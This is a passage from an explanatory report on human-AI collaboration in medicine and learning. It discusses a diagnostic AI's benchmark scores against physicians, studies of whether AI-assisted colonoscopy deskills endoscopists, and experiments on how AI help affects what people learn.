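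A developer can train an AI to meet the calibration condition, but we can only assume that the doctor meets it. The radiologists in the assistance experiment described earlier didn't, because they treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence. If the AI is calibrated with respect to the whole conversation and gives the final prediction, the same equation guarantees that it does at least as well as the doctor, even if she is poorly calibrated. This guarantee doesn't hold if she makes the final decision.

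### When the AI is far ahead

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that works through a simulated case step by step, choosing what to ask and which tests to order. According to *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

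The study compared the AI with individual physicians but didn't test them working together, so it can't show whether a pair would do better or worse than the AI alone. But the scores do imply a limit on what a pair could gain by choosing between the two answers. Of every 100 difficult cases, the AI gets 17 wrong, and if the errors were independent, the physician would be right on about six of those. A pair that always chose the correct answer when either had it would therefore reach 89%, or less if the same cases are hard for both.

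Getting there would be difficult because in another 53 cases out of 100, the AI would be right and the physician wrong. If she corrected three of the AI's mistakes but overruled it in four of those 53 cases, the pair would do worse than the AI alone. The clinicians in Everett's trial, who were much closer to the AI's level, scored a few points below the AI under both protocols.

A person can add more by supplying information than by giving a second opinion. In the simulated cases, the AI could request all the evidence the physicians had. But a doctor in a clinic may notice that a patient is confused about when the pain began, or learn that an apparent fracture is an old injury. She could give the AI that information even if she is much worse at weighing all the evidence. Comparing their accuracy on the same file doesn't measure this contribution.

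Microsoft next plans to test the system with patients at a Boston hospital. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the test will cover triage in emergency waiting rooms. Researchers will compare the AI's assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. If they publish how often each was right when the other was wrong, as well as the two overall scores, hospitals could calculate the most that a physician and the AI might gain by working together, even before anyone designs a protocol.

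## Does working with AI advice erode professionals' skills?

Working with AI advice may erode professionals' skills, but the evidence is thin and mixed. After four Polish clinics began using AI, experienced doctors there found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. Studies in Japan and Norway found no such drop. None of these studies can fully separate lost ability from reduced effort or a change in patients. Signs of lost ability are clearer in accounting and aviation, but in those fields machines took over whole tasks instead of giving advice.

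### Three reasons an unaided score can fall

Suppose a doctor read 76% of wrist X-rays correctly before her hospital bought an AI system. A year later, she reads 70% correctly on days when the system is off. She may have lost skill and now miss hairline fractures even when she tries her hardest. She may be trying less hard because on most days the AI catches what she overlooks. Or the X-rays she reads without AI may have become harder to read.

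The first two count as deskilling because working with the AI caused the drop, but they call for different remedies. The third isn't deskilling. Different evidence would distinguish the three.

| Explanation | Unaided test on a fixed set of images | Colleagues who never had AI | After the AI is removed for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost ability | Her score falls | No drop | She recovers slowly, with practice |
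| Reduced effort | Little or no drop, if she tries hard on tests | No drop | She recovers quickly |
| Harder cases | No drop | The same drop | Her score stays low while the cases stay hard |

A study that only compares everyday results before and after the AI arrived can't choose between these explanations.

### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems for colonoscopy mark suspected growths on the live image, so the protocol is AI-first.

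Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each center after its introduction.

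| | Examinations | With at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference. The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, in a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*.

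If the drop is real, it also affects how we should read trials of AI. Detection was about three points higher with AI than without it in the last two rows, but still about three points lower than before AI arrived, although that second difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials overstated AI's benefit because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors who worked without AI in those trials had used it before.

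### What else could explain the Polish result

The patients and the doctors' workload may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, during the study, and the centers used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. After the centers introduced AI, patients were more often men, which should have raised the detection rate, and slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The researchers could adjust for sex and age, but they didn't know the reason for the examination in more than a third of cases. Zhou adds that it is unclear from the paper whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to examinations with or without AI.

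Detection in the Polish study was lower than expected both with and without AI. In an earlier randomized trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth. With the same doctors and similar patients, that gain would have taken the Polish rate from 28.4% to about 34%, but the rate with AI was only 25.3%. A drop in the share of patients with adenomas could explain both results, and so could a loss of ability that hurt the doctors even when they had AI's help. If they had made less effort only on days without AI, we would expect a higher rate on the days with it. This comparison is weak evidence, because many studies of everyday practice have found that AI doesn't raise detection at all.

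Three months is also a short time to lose an ability built up over decades, and the data include an average of only about 39 examinations with AI per doctor. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in so short a period. They use this argument to rule out a gradual change unrelated to AI, but it is an equally strong reason to doubt that the doctors lost ability.

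They favor an explanation closer to reduced effort, in which doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less over colonoscopy images when AI was on, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. The researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back, which would have been the most useful check.

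The drop was also very uneven. The last column here comes from subtracting each center's earlier examinations from its total.

| Center | Before AI | After AI arrived, switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |

Detection rates fell most at the centers where they started highest. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good run is followed by a more ordinary one. Without Center 3, the overall drop would be about 4.5 points and could be due to chance. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. The five women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. There is no obvious reason AI would affect women so much more, so the difference may reflect chance or the patients they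 saw.

The doctors also did not find fewer of the most dangerous growths. They found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and cancers in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they suggest that the adenomas the doctors missed were mainly less advanced ones.

Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, classes the Polish finding as a "signal", its label for results from a single study or a design open to other explanations. That classification seems right.

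### Three years in Yokohama

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed endoscopists at one Japanese hospital from 2021 to 2023. The hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without AI. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists did these examinations.

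The researchers grouped the doctors by whether their detection rate was at least 25% before the AI arrived, then tracked each group with a running score of whether doctors were doing better or worse than an acceptable standard. Without AI, the group with higher initial rates improved over time, and the other group didn't change significantly. *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a conference report on the same study, gives detection rates of 32.4% without AI and 40.5% with it. Both figures combine all three years, so they can't show whether the rate without AI rose or fell.

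The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) called the Japanese study reassuring, but noted that it covered a single hospital and that the research team included developers of the AI system. It contrasted the study with the Polish result, which it wrongly described as strongest among less experienced endoscopists. All 19 Polish doctors were highly experienced.

The study is weaker evidence against deskilling than the editorial suggests. Doctors often improve over three years of practice, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. If ordinary practice would have raised the doctors' detection rate by five points and using AI reduced that gain by two, the rate would still have risen by three. A running score measured against a fixed standard can also miss a decline, because a very good doctor can get worse and still beat the standard.

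The interaction protocol probably doesn't explain why the two studies disagree. In both, the AI marked growths on the live image, and doctors alternated between examinations with and without it, by day in Poland and by room in Yokohama. The studies differed more in their patients and length. About two-thirds of the Yokohama patients came for screening or after a stool test, while few of the Polish patients had a positive stool test and many had symptoms or no recorded reason. The Yokohama study also lasted much longer, so an early drop in effort could have faded as doctors got used to the system.

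Another dispute concerns what the Yokohama doctors found. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) points out that the group without AI had significantly more high-grade adenomas and cancers, and suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) answers that the cancers averaged about 2 centimeters across, so doctors were unlikely to have missed them because of the AI, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching didn't capture.

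The counts support the team's caution. In groups of equal size, there were 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, a small difference. The percentages that both sides quote, 4.6% and 3.0%, seem to be shares of the adenomas found rather than of patients, and the AI group had more small adenomas, which would lower its percentage. The number of cancers differed more, with 31 without AI and 16 with it. If that reflects a difference between the patients, the groups were less alike than the matching implies.

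### Taking the AI away in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a replication. In this trial, 13 Norwegian endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimeters or more. This measure is easier to record than the adenoma rate because it needs no laboratory analysis, but it depends on the doctor's estimate of size and leaves out polyps under 5 millimeters.

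| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Among the experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better.

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before (95% confidence interval, 24% lower to 12% higher). The Polish study's adjusted estimate was 31% lower (interval, 11% to 47% lower). Allowing for the different measures, the Norwegian result makes a drop as large as the Polish estimate unlikely for these doctors, but a smaller drop remains possible.

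The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention. That could also explain why they kept their skill, since doctors who ignore the AI have no reason to become dependent on it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest instead that the Polish drop may be temporary and disappear once the AI is withdrawn. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians worked without it after it had been withdrawn. A temporary drop would fit reduced effort better than lost ability, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

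A better trial would randomly assign doctors, rather than patients or days, to work with or without AI for a year. Both groups would then look for growths in the same recorded videos without AI, and the researchers would also time their inspections in the clinic. The researchers would then remove the AI and repeat the tests to see whether any loss lasted.

### Accountants and pilots

Lost ability is easier to recognize when people have forgotten how to do a task, because trying harder doesn't bring the procedure back. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

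In a reply to letters about the Polish study (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori compare their result with the loss of manual skill among pilots, citing Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the needles* (2016). In that 2016 study, 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator. Recent practice predicted their precision better than total flying experience did.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied both the handling and the thinking involved in flying. They tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation.

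| Held up fairly well | Caused more problems |
|---|---|
| Scanning the instruments | Keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display |
| Controlling the aircraft by hand | Deciding which navigation step came next |
| | Recognizing that an instrument had failed |

The two studies agree less on manual control, perhaps because a pilot can fly safely and still be less precise than a colleague who practices often. Neither tested the same pilots before and after years of automation, so some of the weaknesses may have been there from the start. But the second study fits Bainbridge's argument that knowledge fades as well as manual skill, which suggests a risk for medicine, where AI mostly takes over thinking.

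An autopilot flies the plane and the accounting system did the accountants' tasks, so both are closer to delegation or replacement than to advice. An endoscopist with AI still steers the camera and looks at the bowel. Because people who receive advice keep practicing much of the task, we would expect them to lose less skill, and to lose it more slowly.

### Does it matter if the AI is better?

Losing some skills does little harm. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He says the technology improved over the next 15 to 20 years until surgeons could handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

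van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter that shares the Polish paper's title, call this kind of change "skill reallocation". If AI reliably spots growths, an endoscopist can spend less attention on watching every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that people need when the AI is absent, working poorly or misleading.

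Contrary to the letter, the Polish study doesn't establish that such reallocation is already happening. It measured a drop in one skill and no gain in another. To show reallocation, researchers would have to find that doctors had become better at something else, such as inspecting the whole bowel.

A doctor's loss of skill may lead to more mistakes when the AI is working than when it is down. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 wrist X-rays a year and the AI is down for 1% of them. If the doctor's unaided accuracy falls from 76% to 70%, she makes about six more mistakes on those 100 images. On the other 9,900, she sees the AI's answer but still decides for herself. By the earlier calculation, her accuracy on these drops from 79.5% to 75.4%, which means about 410 more mistakes.

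So the loss of skill matters most when the AI is working, as long as the doctor has the final say. The hospital could avoid those 410 mistakes by letting the AI decide alone, since its 80% accuracy doesn't depend on her skill. The AI's higher accuracy is an argument for replacing the doctor, but not for disregarding her skill under a protocol that relies on her to catch the AI's errors. Outages matter more in work where a single mistake can be catastrophic, such as flying.

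Another reason to keep the skill is that an AI may do badly on unusual cases that its training data lacked. About 13% of the patients in the Norwegian trial had inflammatory bowel disease, which can change how precancerous tissue looks. Pedersen and colleagues warn that the AI's training images may not have included such cases. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025) worry that endoscopists will wait for the AI's marks instead of searching for themselves, and so miss growths that it doesn't recognize, especially sessile serrated lesions, which look quite different from ordinary adenomas. The Polish study left these lesions out of its detection rate, so it can't show whether doctors became worse at finding them.

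The surgeons Chehade describes lost a skill that they had needed for rare emergencies. Better tools later made many of those emergencies manageable, but until those tools arrived, patients still needed someone who could open the abdomen. A hospital that expects AI to make a skill unnecessary likewise needs people who have that skill until AI can replace it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and practicing regularly without it.

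## Which protocols help people learn or keep a skill?

No experiment has yet shown that either human-first or AI-first protocols leave people more skilled. Stronger evidence shows that people learn less when they let an AI do the work. AI can also help people learn, especially when it gives hints or explanations and leaves the person to solve the problem. Most of this evidence comes from people who were learning or practicing a simple task and took a test within minutes, so it applies more to learning a skill than to keeping one.

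### How to test for learning

Suppose a hospital wants to know which protocol best teaches trainees to read wrist X-rays. It could randomly assign some trainees to see the AI's answer first, others to answer before seeing it, and a third group to practice on the same images without AI. A week or two later, everyone would read X-rays without AI. These would have to be new, because trainees might remember the answers to the old ones.

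*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) sets out a test of this kind for fact-checking and adds a fourth group that spends the practice time on something unrelated. Suppose trainees are later tested without AI, and they read 70% of new X-rays correctly whether they practiced with AI or without it, while those who didn't practice read 60% correctly. Practice with AI then taught as much as ordinary practice did. If the trainees who practiced with AI would score 90% with it switched back on, the 20-point gap measures how much the AI helps while they are using it. Without the other groups, researchers could easily mistake that gap for lost skill.

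Testing after a delay matters because an immediate test can rank learning methods wrongly. In an experiment by Roediger and Karpicke (2006), students who reread a passage remembered more of it after five minutes than students who practiced recalling it, but less after two days and after a week. A protocol that makes practice harder could therefore look worse in a single session and better a week later.

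### Free access to answers

In the best-known experiment on free access, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some high school math classes a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Other classes got a guarded version, instructed to guide students toward the answer instead of giving it away, and a control group had no AI. The study involved nearly a thousand students, according to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The ordinary version raised practice scores by 48% and the guarded version by 127%. When the students lost access, those who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than the control group, while those who had used the guarded version largely avoided the loss. Bastani and colleagues think students used the ordinary version as a "crutch".

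These percentages are relative to the control group's low scores. On a scale from 0 to 100, the drop on the exam was about five points. The drop is also less certain than the abstract suggests, because the researchers assigned whole classrooms. There were only 44 classrooms, and standard methods can overstate the precision of results from so few groups. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the data with methods designed for this problem in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*.

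| Effect compared with no AI, in points out of 100 | Practice with AI | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 | +13.7 | −5.4 (95% interval −12.4 to 1.5) |
| Guarded GPT-4 | +36.1 | −0.4 (95% interval −4.2 to 3.3) |

The best estimate for the ordinary version is still a loss of five points, but chance could explain both that loss and the difference between the two versions on the exam. The most reliable result is that the guarded version raised practice scores by 36 points without any detectable gain on the exam. The students took the exam minutes after practicing, on problems paired with the ones they had just done, so even a small amount of learning had a good chance of showing up.

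*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) randomized individuals instead of classrooms. In three experiments, adults recruited online solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

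| | People analyzed | Solved alone: after AI | Solved alone: no AI | Skipped: after AI | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could solve that many without knowing anything about fractions. This removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so more of the weakest participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment used an unaided pretest instead, and the gap shrank from 17 points to six.

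Part of the remaining gap is due to effort. Participants earned the same amount however many problems they solved, and they could skip any problem. In the second fractions experiment, the AI group solved 79% of the problems they attempted, and the control group solved 83%. Both groups had started at about the same level, but the control group had just solved 11 problems by hand. The AI group may therefore have missed some practice, or found it annoying to go back to working alone. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

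An experiment with programmers tested understanding more directly. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software engineers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library they had never used. Half could ask a GPT-4o assistant, which was able to write the complete code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where the research took place, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. (The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points, so the second average may be closer to the 65% in Anthropic's chart.)

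The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs to check an AI's work. The engineers without AI ran into more errors during the task and had to fix them alone, which may be how they learned. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing to the assistant. But four of the 26 engineers without AI ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI finished it.

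These experiments lasted about an hour or less per person or session. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of data from ALEKS, an online math platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points on a graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. On supervised tests, their odds of getting word problems right fell by 25% relative to graph problems (95% interval 2% to 44%). A drop of that size would lower a 60% chance of a correct answer to about 53%.

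The link to AI is indirect because nobody recorded which of these students used it. Still, the odds of a right answer on word problems rose sharply on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones, and a change in the curriculum or in the students would not easily produce both. Trattner cites a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that found a similar pattern among 26,811 Chinese secondary students. After students adopted AI, homework scores rose and closed-book exam scores fell.

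### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

Within the AI groups, people's later scores varied a lot with how they used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the engineers who had AI into six patterns of use.

| What the engineers did | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
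| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had the AI find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The seven who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the engineers without AI. The 86% comes from only two people, so it is weak evidence that asking questions afterward works better than coding alone.

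In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. Working alone later, they solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints and 77% for the control group. Those who asked for answers scored 11 points lower than on their pretest, while those who asked for hints scored 5 points higher.

None of this proves that asking for hints causes better learning. A programmer who partly understands a library can ask about concepts and write the code, while one who is lost may feel forced to ask for all the code. This is less of a concern in the fractions experiment, because the people who asked for answers were about as accurate on the pretest as the others. But they may have cared less about the task, which a pretest of three easy problems wouldn't reveal.

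In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who thought aloud in their messages to an AI assistant later played the board game Othello better without it. The association held after the researchers adjusted for earlier skill, but they measured that skill only by one unaided move, the player's confidence in it and a self-rating.

To get around this problem, researchers can randomize something that changes how people use the AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) randomized how many points were deducted for using help. In their experiment, 124 adults worked out the order of six objects from a list of clues, first for eight minutes alone, then for 20 minutes with or without a help button, then alone again. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each click on the button revealed the correct position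 of one object and deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point.

| During the middle phase | Gain in correctly placed objects per minute |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1.95 |
| Expensive help | 1.66 |
| Cheap help | 1.32 |

The order is what we would expect if easy help interferes with learning, but the differences could be due to chance. About 40% of people with the button never clicked it, which would make any effect harder to detect. In the final phase, the three groups were equally accurate, but the easy-help group was slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle versus 92 for the group without AI.

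Wu and colleagues also found that people who worked longer before asking for help improved more. After accounting for that time, the number of requests made no difference. This is the best hint so far that people can use an AI often without learning less. However, people chose how long to work alone, and those who were already getting better at the puzzles had less reason to ask early.

Another approach is to keep the AI the same but draw people's attention to their own behavior. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that metacognitive feedback, which prompts people to reflect on their own thinking, reduced how much work participants handed over to a language model while practicing fractions. Unlike Liu's participants, they knew from the start that they would later take a test without the model.

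### Does answering first help people learn?

Several of these studies suggest that people should work on a problem before getting help, as human-first protocols require. The most direct test with a delayed follow-up didn't find an advantage in doing so. Trattner describes a study in which 552 American adults judged ten health claims under one of three arrangements. The answer-first group got the AI's verdict and explanation immediately. The evidence-first group saw evidence and had to make a judgment before seeing the same verdict. The third group practiced with sources and no AI. A median of eight days later, 474 of the participants judged 16 new claims with evidence but no AI.

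The evidence-first group had lower odds of a right answer than the answer-first group (odds ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.62 to 1.00). If the answer-first group got 70% right, the evidence-first group would get about 65% right, with a range from 59% to 70%. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that the evidence-first protocol helps people learn, and the protocol may do some harm.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, though, because the two groups also differed in whether people could revise their answers and in how much feedback they received. The AI was always right, which may have favored the answer-first group, since nobody in it had to unlearn a mistake. Trattner doesn't give a delayed result for the group that practiced with sources, and no group skipped the practice, so we can't tell from his account whether either AI group learned anything.

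Trattner also reports a test given right after practice. The answer-first group was right on 89% of claims with the AI and 69% without it, and the evidence-first group on 92% and 64%. But everyone did the claims without AI last, when they may have been tired, so the gaps don't cleanly measure the AI's contribution, which is why the delayed test was necessary.

Earlier experiments by Gajos and Mamykina (2022), which Trattner also cites, compared three ways of giving nutrition advice. People who saw a recommendation and an explanation before deciding made better choices but didn't learn. Those who chose first and then saw the same recommendation and explanation didn't learn either. People did learn when they saw an explanation without a recommendation and had to work out the choice themselves.

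This suggests why human-first protocols might fail to teach. Once people have answered and seen the AI's verdict, they have little reason to study its explanation. Without a verdict, they have to read and apply the explanation because it is the only help available. The same reasoning supports Miller's proposal to give doctors evidence without a diagnosis, although nobody has shown that this would keep their skills from declining. The nutrition experiments were short and tested people soon afterward.

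Explanations can also teach when they come with a recommendation, if they address what the person is likely to get wrong. Buçinca and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary explanations, which justify only the AI's choice, with contrastive ones, which show why that choice is better than the one the person would probably have made. Trattner reports that people who got contrastive explanations did better on an immediate test without AI. For the wrist X-ray, an ordinary explanation would point to the fracture line. A contrastive one might add that the line looks like a blood vessel but that a vessel would not reach the edge of the bone, a rule the doctor could use on the next image.

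### When the AI is the teacher

In the examples so far, people were trying to get a task done and learning was a side effect. People may learn more from an AI when it is used to teach. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practiced math problems with hints from ChatGPT, with hints from human tutors, or without help. ChatGPT's hints led to a learning gain of 17%, compared with about 2% without help. The difference in learning gains between ChatGPT's hints and the tutors' was not statistically significant.

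He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Tutor*, separated teaching with AI from assistance by AI in an experiment with 336 second-year medical students at a Chinese hospital. All attended a lecture and then watched a 25-minute video in which a specialist explained ten real cases of possible lung cancer. For half of the students, the scans in the video included an AI's markings, measurements and estimated probability of cancer, which the specialist talked through. The students then judged 30 scans, with or without the AI's output. The AI alone was right on 85% of these scans.

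| | Tested without AI | Tested with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without AI | 68% | 75% |
| Trained with AI | 71% | 81% |

Training with the AI's markings raised unaided accuracy by about three points, partly because the students suspected cancer less readily. They cleared 67% of the harmless nodules instead of 57%, but caught 75% of the cancers instead of 79%. Their ability to tell the two apart, measured by the signal detection formula used earlier, rose only from about 0.97 to 1.12. He and colleagues don't report a delay between training and test, so the gain may not have lasted.

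The training also seems to have helped students use the AI later. Those who had trained with it disagreed with its right answers 16% of the time, compared with 23% for the others. Both groups disagreed with its wrong answers about two-thirds of the time. He and colleagues believe that the students had learned to judge the AI better, not just become more comfortable with it. But the students could also have become better at reading scans, which would make them agree with right answers more often even if they ignored the AI.

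In this experiment, a human teacher chose the cases and explained the AI's output. The result supports using AI in a lesson, but it doesn't show that a student would learn the same things by reading a day's scans with the AI.

The longest follow-up in these studies is two months, in an experiment by Corbett and Tangen that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalyzed. The 375 participants, who all had strong misconceptions about psychology, either discussed their misconception with an AI that tried to correct it, read a textbook passage, or talked to an AI about a neutral subject. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the misconception was 37 points lower after the corrective conversation than after the neutral one, and still 21 points lower two months later. The corrective conversation's advantage over the textbook passage was 10 points at first and 8 after two months. People can therefore retain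 what an AI teaches them, although remembering that one belief is wrong is easier than applying a skill to a new case, such as reading a new X-ray.

### Why effort before help might work, and when it teaches the wrong lesson

Psychologists have good reasons to expect people to learn more if they try first. Retrieving a fact or method from memory makes it easier to retrieve again, as the experiment on rereading showed. A failed attempt also shows people what they don't know, so they can look for it in the explanation. Liu and colleagues add that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of, and may give up too soon. Researchers call obstacles like having to try first "desirable difficulties" when they slow people down during practice but improve what they remember.

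However, a human-first protocol doesn't guarantee effort, because a doctor who knows the AI's answer is one click away can record a quick guess. Also, much of the memory research used facts and texts, while reading X-rays depends on recognizing patterns. People learn to recognize patterns largely by judging many examples and finding out whether they were right.

That last step depends on where the answer comes from. If the doctor from the earlier examples treats the AI as an answer key, it will correct her on the 344 images per 1,000 where they disagree. The AI is right on 192 of these and wrong on 152, so 44% of its corrections would teach her something false. For a trainee who is right only 60% of the time, about 27% of the same AI's corrections would be wrong, assuming independent errors. An AI can therefore be useful for training beginners even if it is a poor way to train experienced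 doctors.

People pick up an AI's mistakes. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an experiment by Vicente and colleagues in which 86 medical students classified simulated samples. Some of the students used an AI that was always wrong about one type of sample. When those students later worked alone, they misclassified 26% of samples of that type, compared with 1% for students who had never used the AI. Their answers on new, ambiguous samples were also biased in the same direction.

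Feedback from confirmed results should avoid this. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalyzed another experiment, in which Cabitza and Vicente trained medical students with an AI's advice, with advice and a confidence score, or with feedback after each case on whether the student and the AI had been right. Some cases depended on a sign of disease that nobody had told the students about.

| Later accuracy without AI | Advice | Advice and confidence | Feedback |
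|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with the hidden sign | 48% | 46% | 56% |
| Other cases | 78% | 80% | 74% |
| All cases | 65% | 66% | 66% |

The improvement in the first row may not reflect learning, because the right answer to every case with the hidden sign was "positive". Students who had merely become more likely to answer "positive" would also have done better on those cases and worse on some others, which is the pattern in the table. The theory remains plausible, but this experiment doesn't confirm it.

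### Scheduled work without AI

A simpler way to preserve a skill is to use it regularly without the AI, as both Bainbridge and van de Sande and colleagues suggest. Pilots who have practiced recently fly more precisely by hand, which offers some support, but the cause may be something else associated with recent practice, such as flying shorter routes or enjoying manual flying.

Nobody appears to have tested such a schedule by randomly assigning professionals to it and measuring their skill later. The colonoscopy studies in Poland and Yokohama come closest, although they weren't designed for this, because their doctors kept doing some examinations without AI. If the Polish drop was a real loss of skill, alternating between aided and unaided work may not be enough to prevent it, but neither study compared different amounts of unaided work.

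Suppose that the doctor from the earlier examples would see her unaided accuracy fall from 76% to 70% in a year if she used the AI on every X-ray, and that the hospital instead has her read one in ten without it. If this practice does nothing for her skill, she will make about five more mistakes per 1,000 images than if she had used the AI on all of them. If it preserves her skill completely, she will make about 38 fewer. The schedule would reduce her total mistakes if it prevented more than about an eighth of the loss in accuracy. This assumes that all mistakes are equally serious. A hospital would also have trouble defending a cancer missed while it had deliberately switched the AI off.

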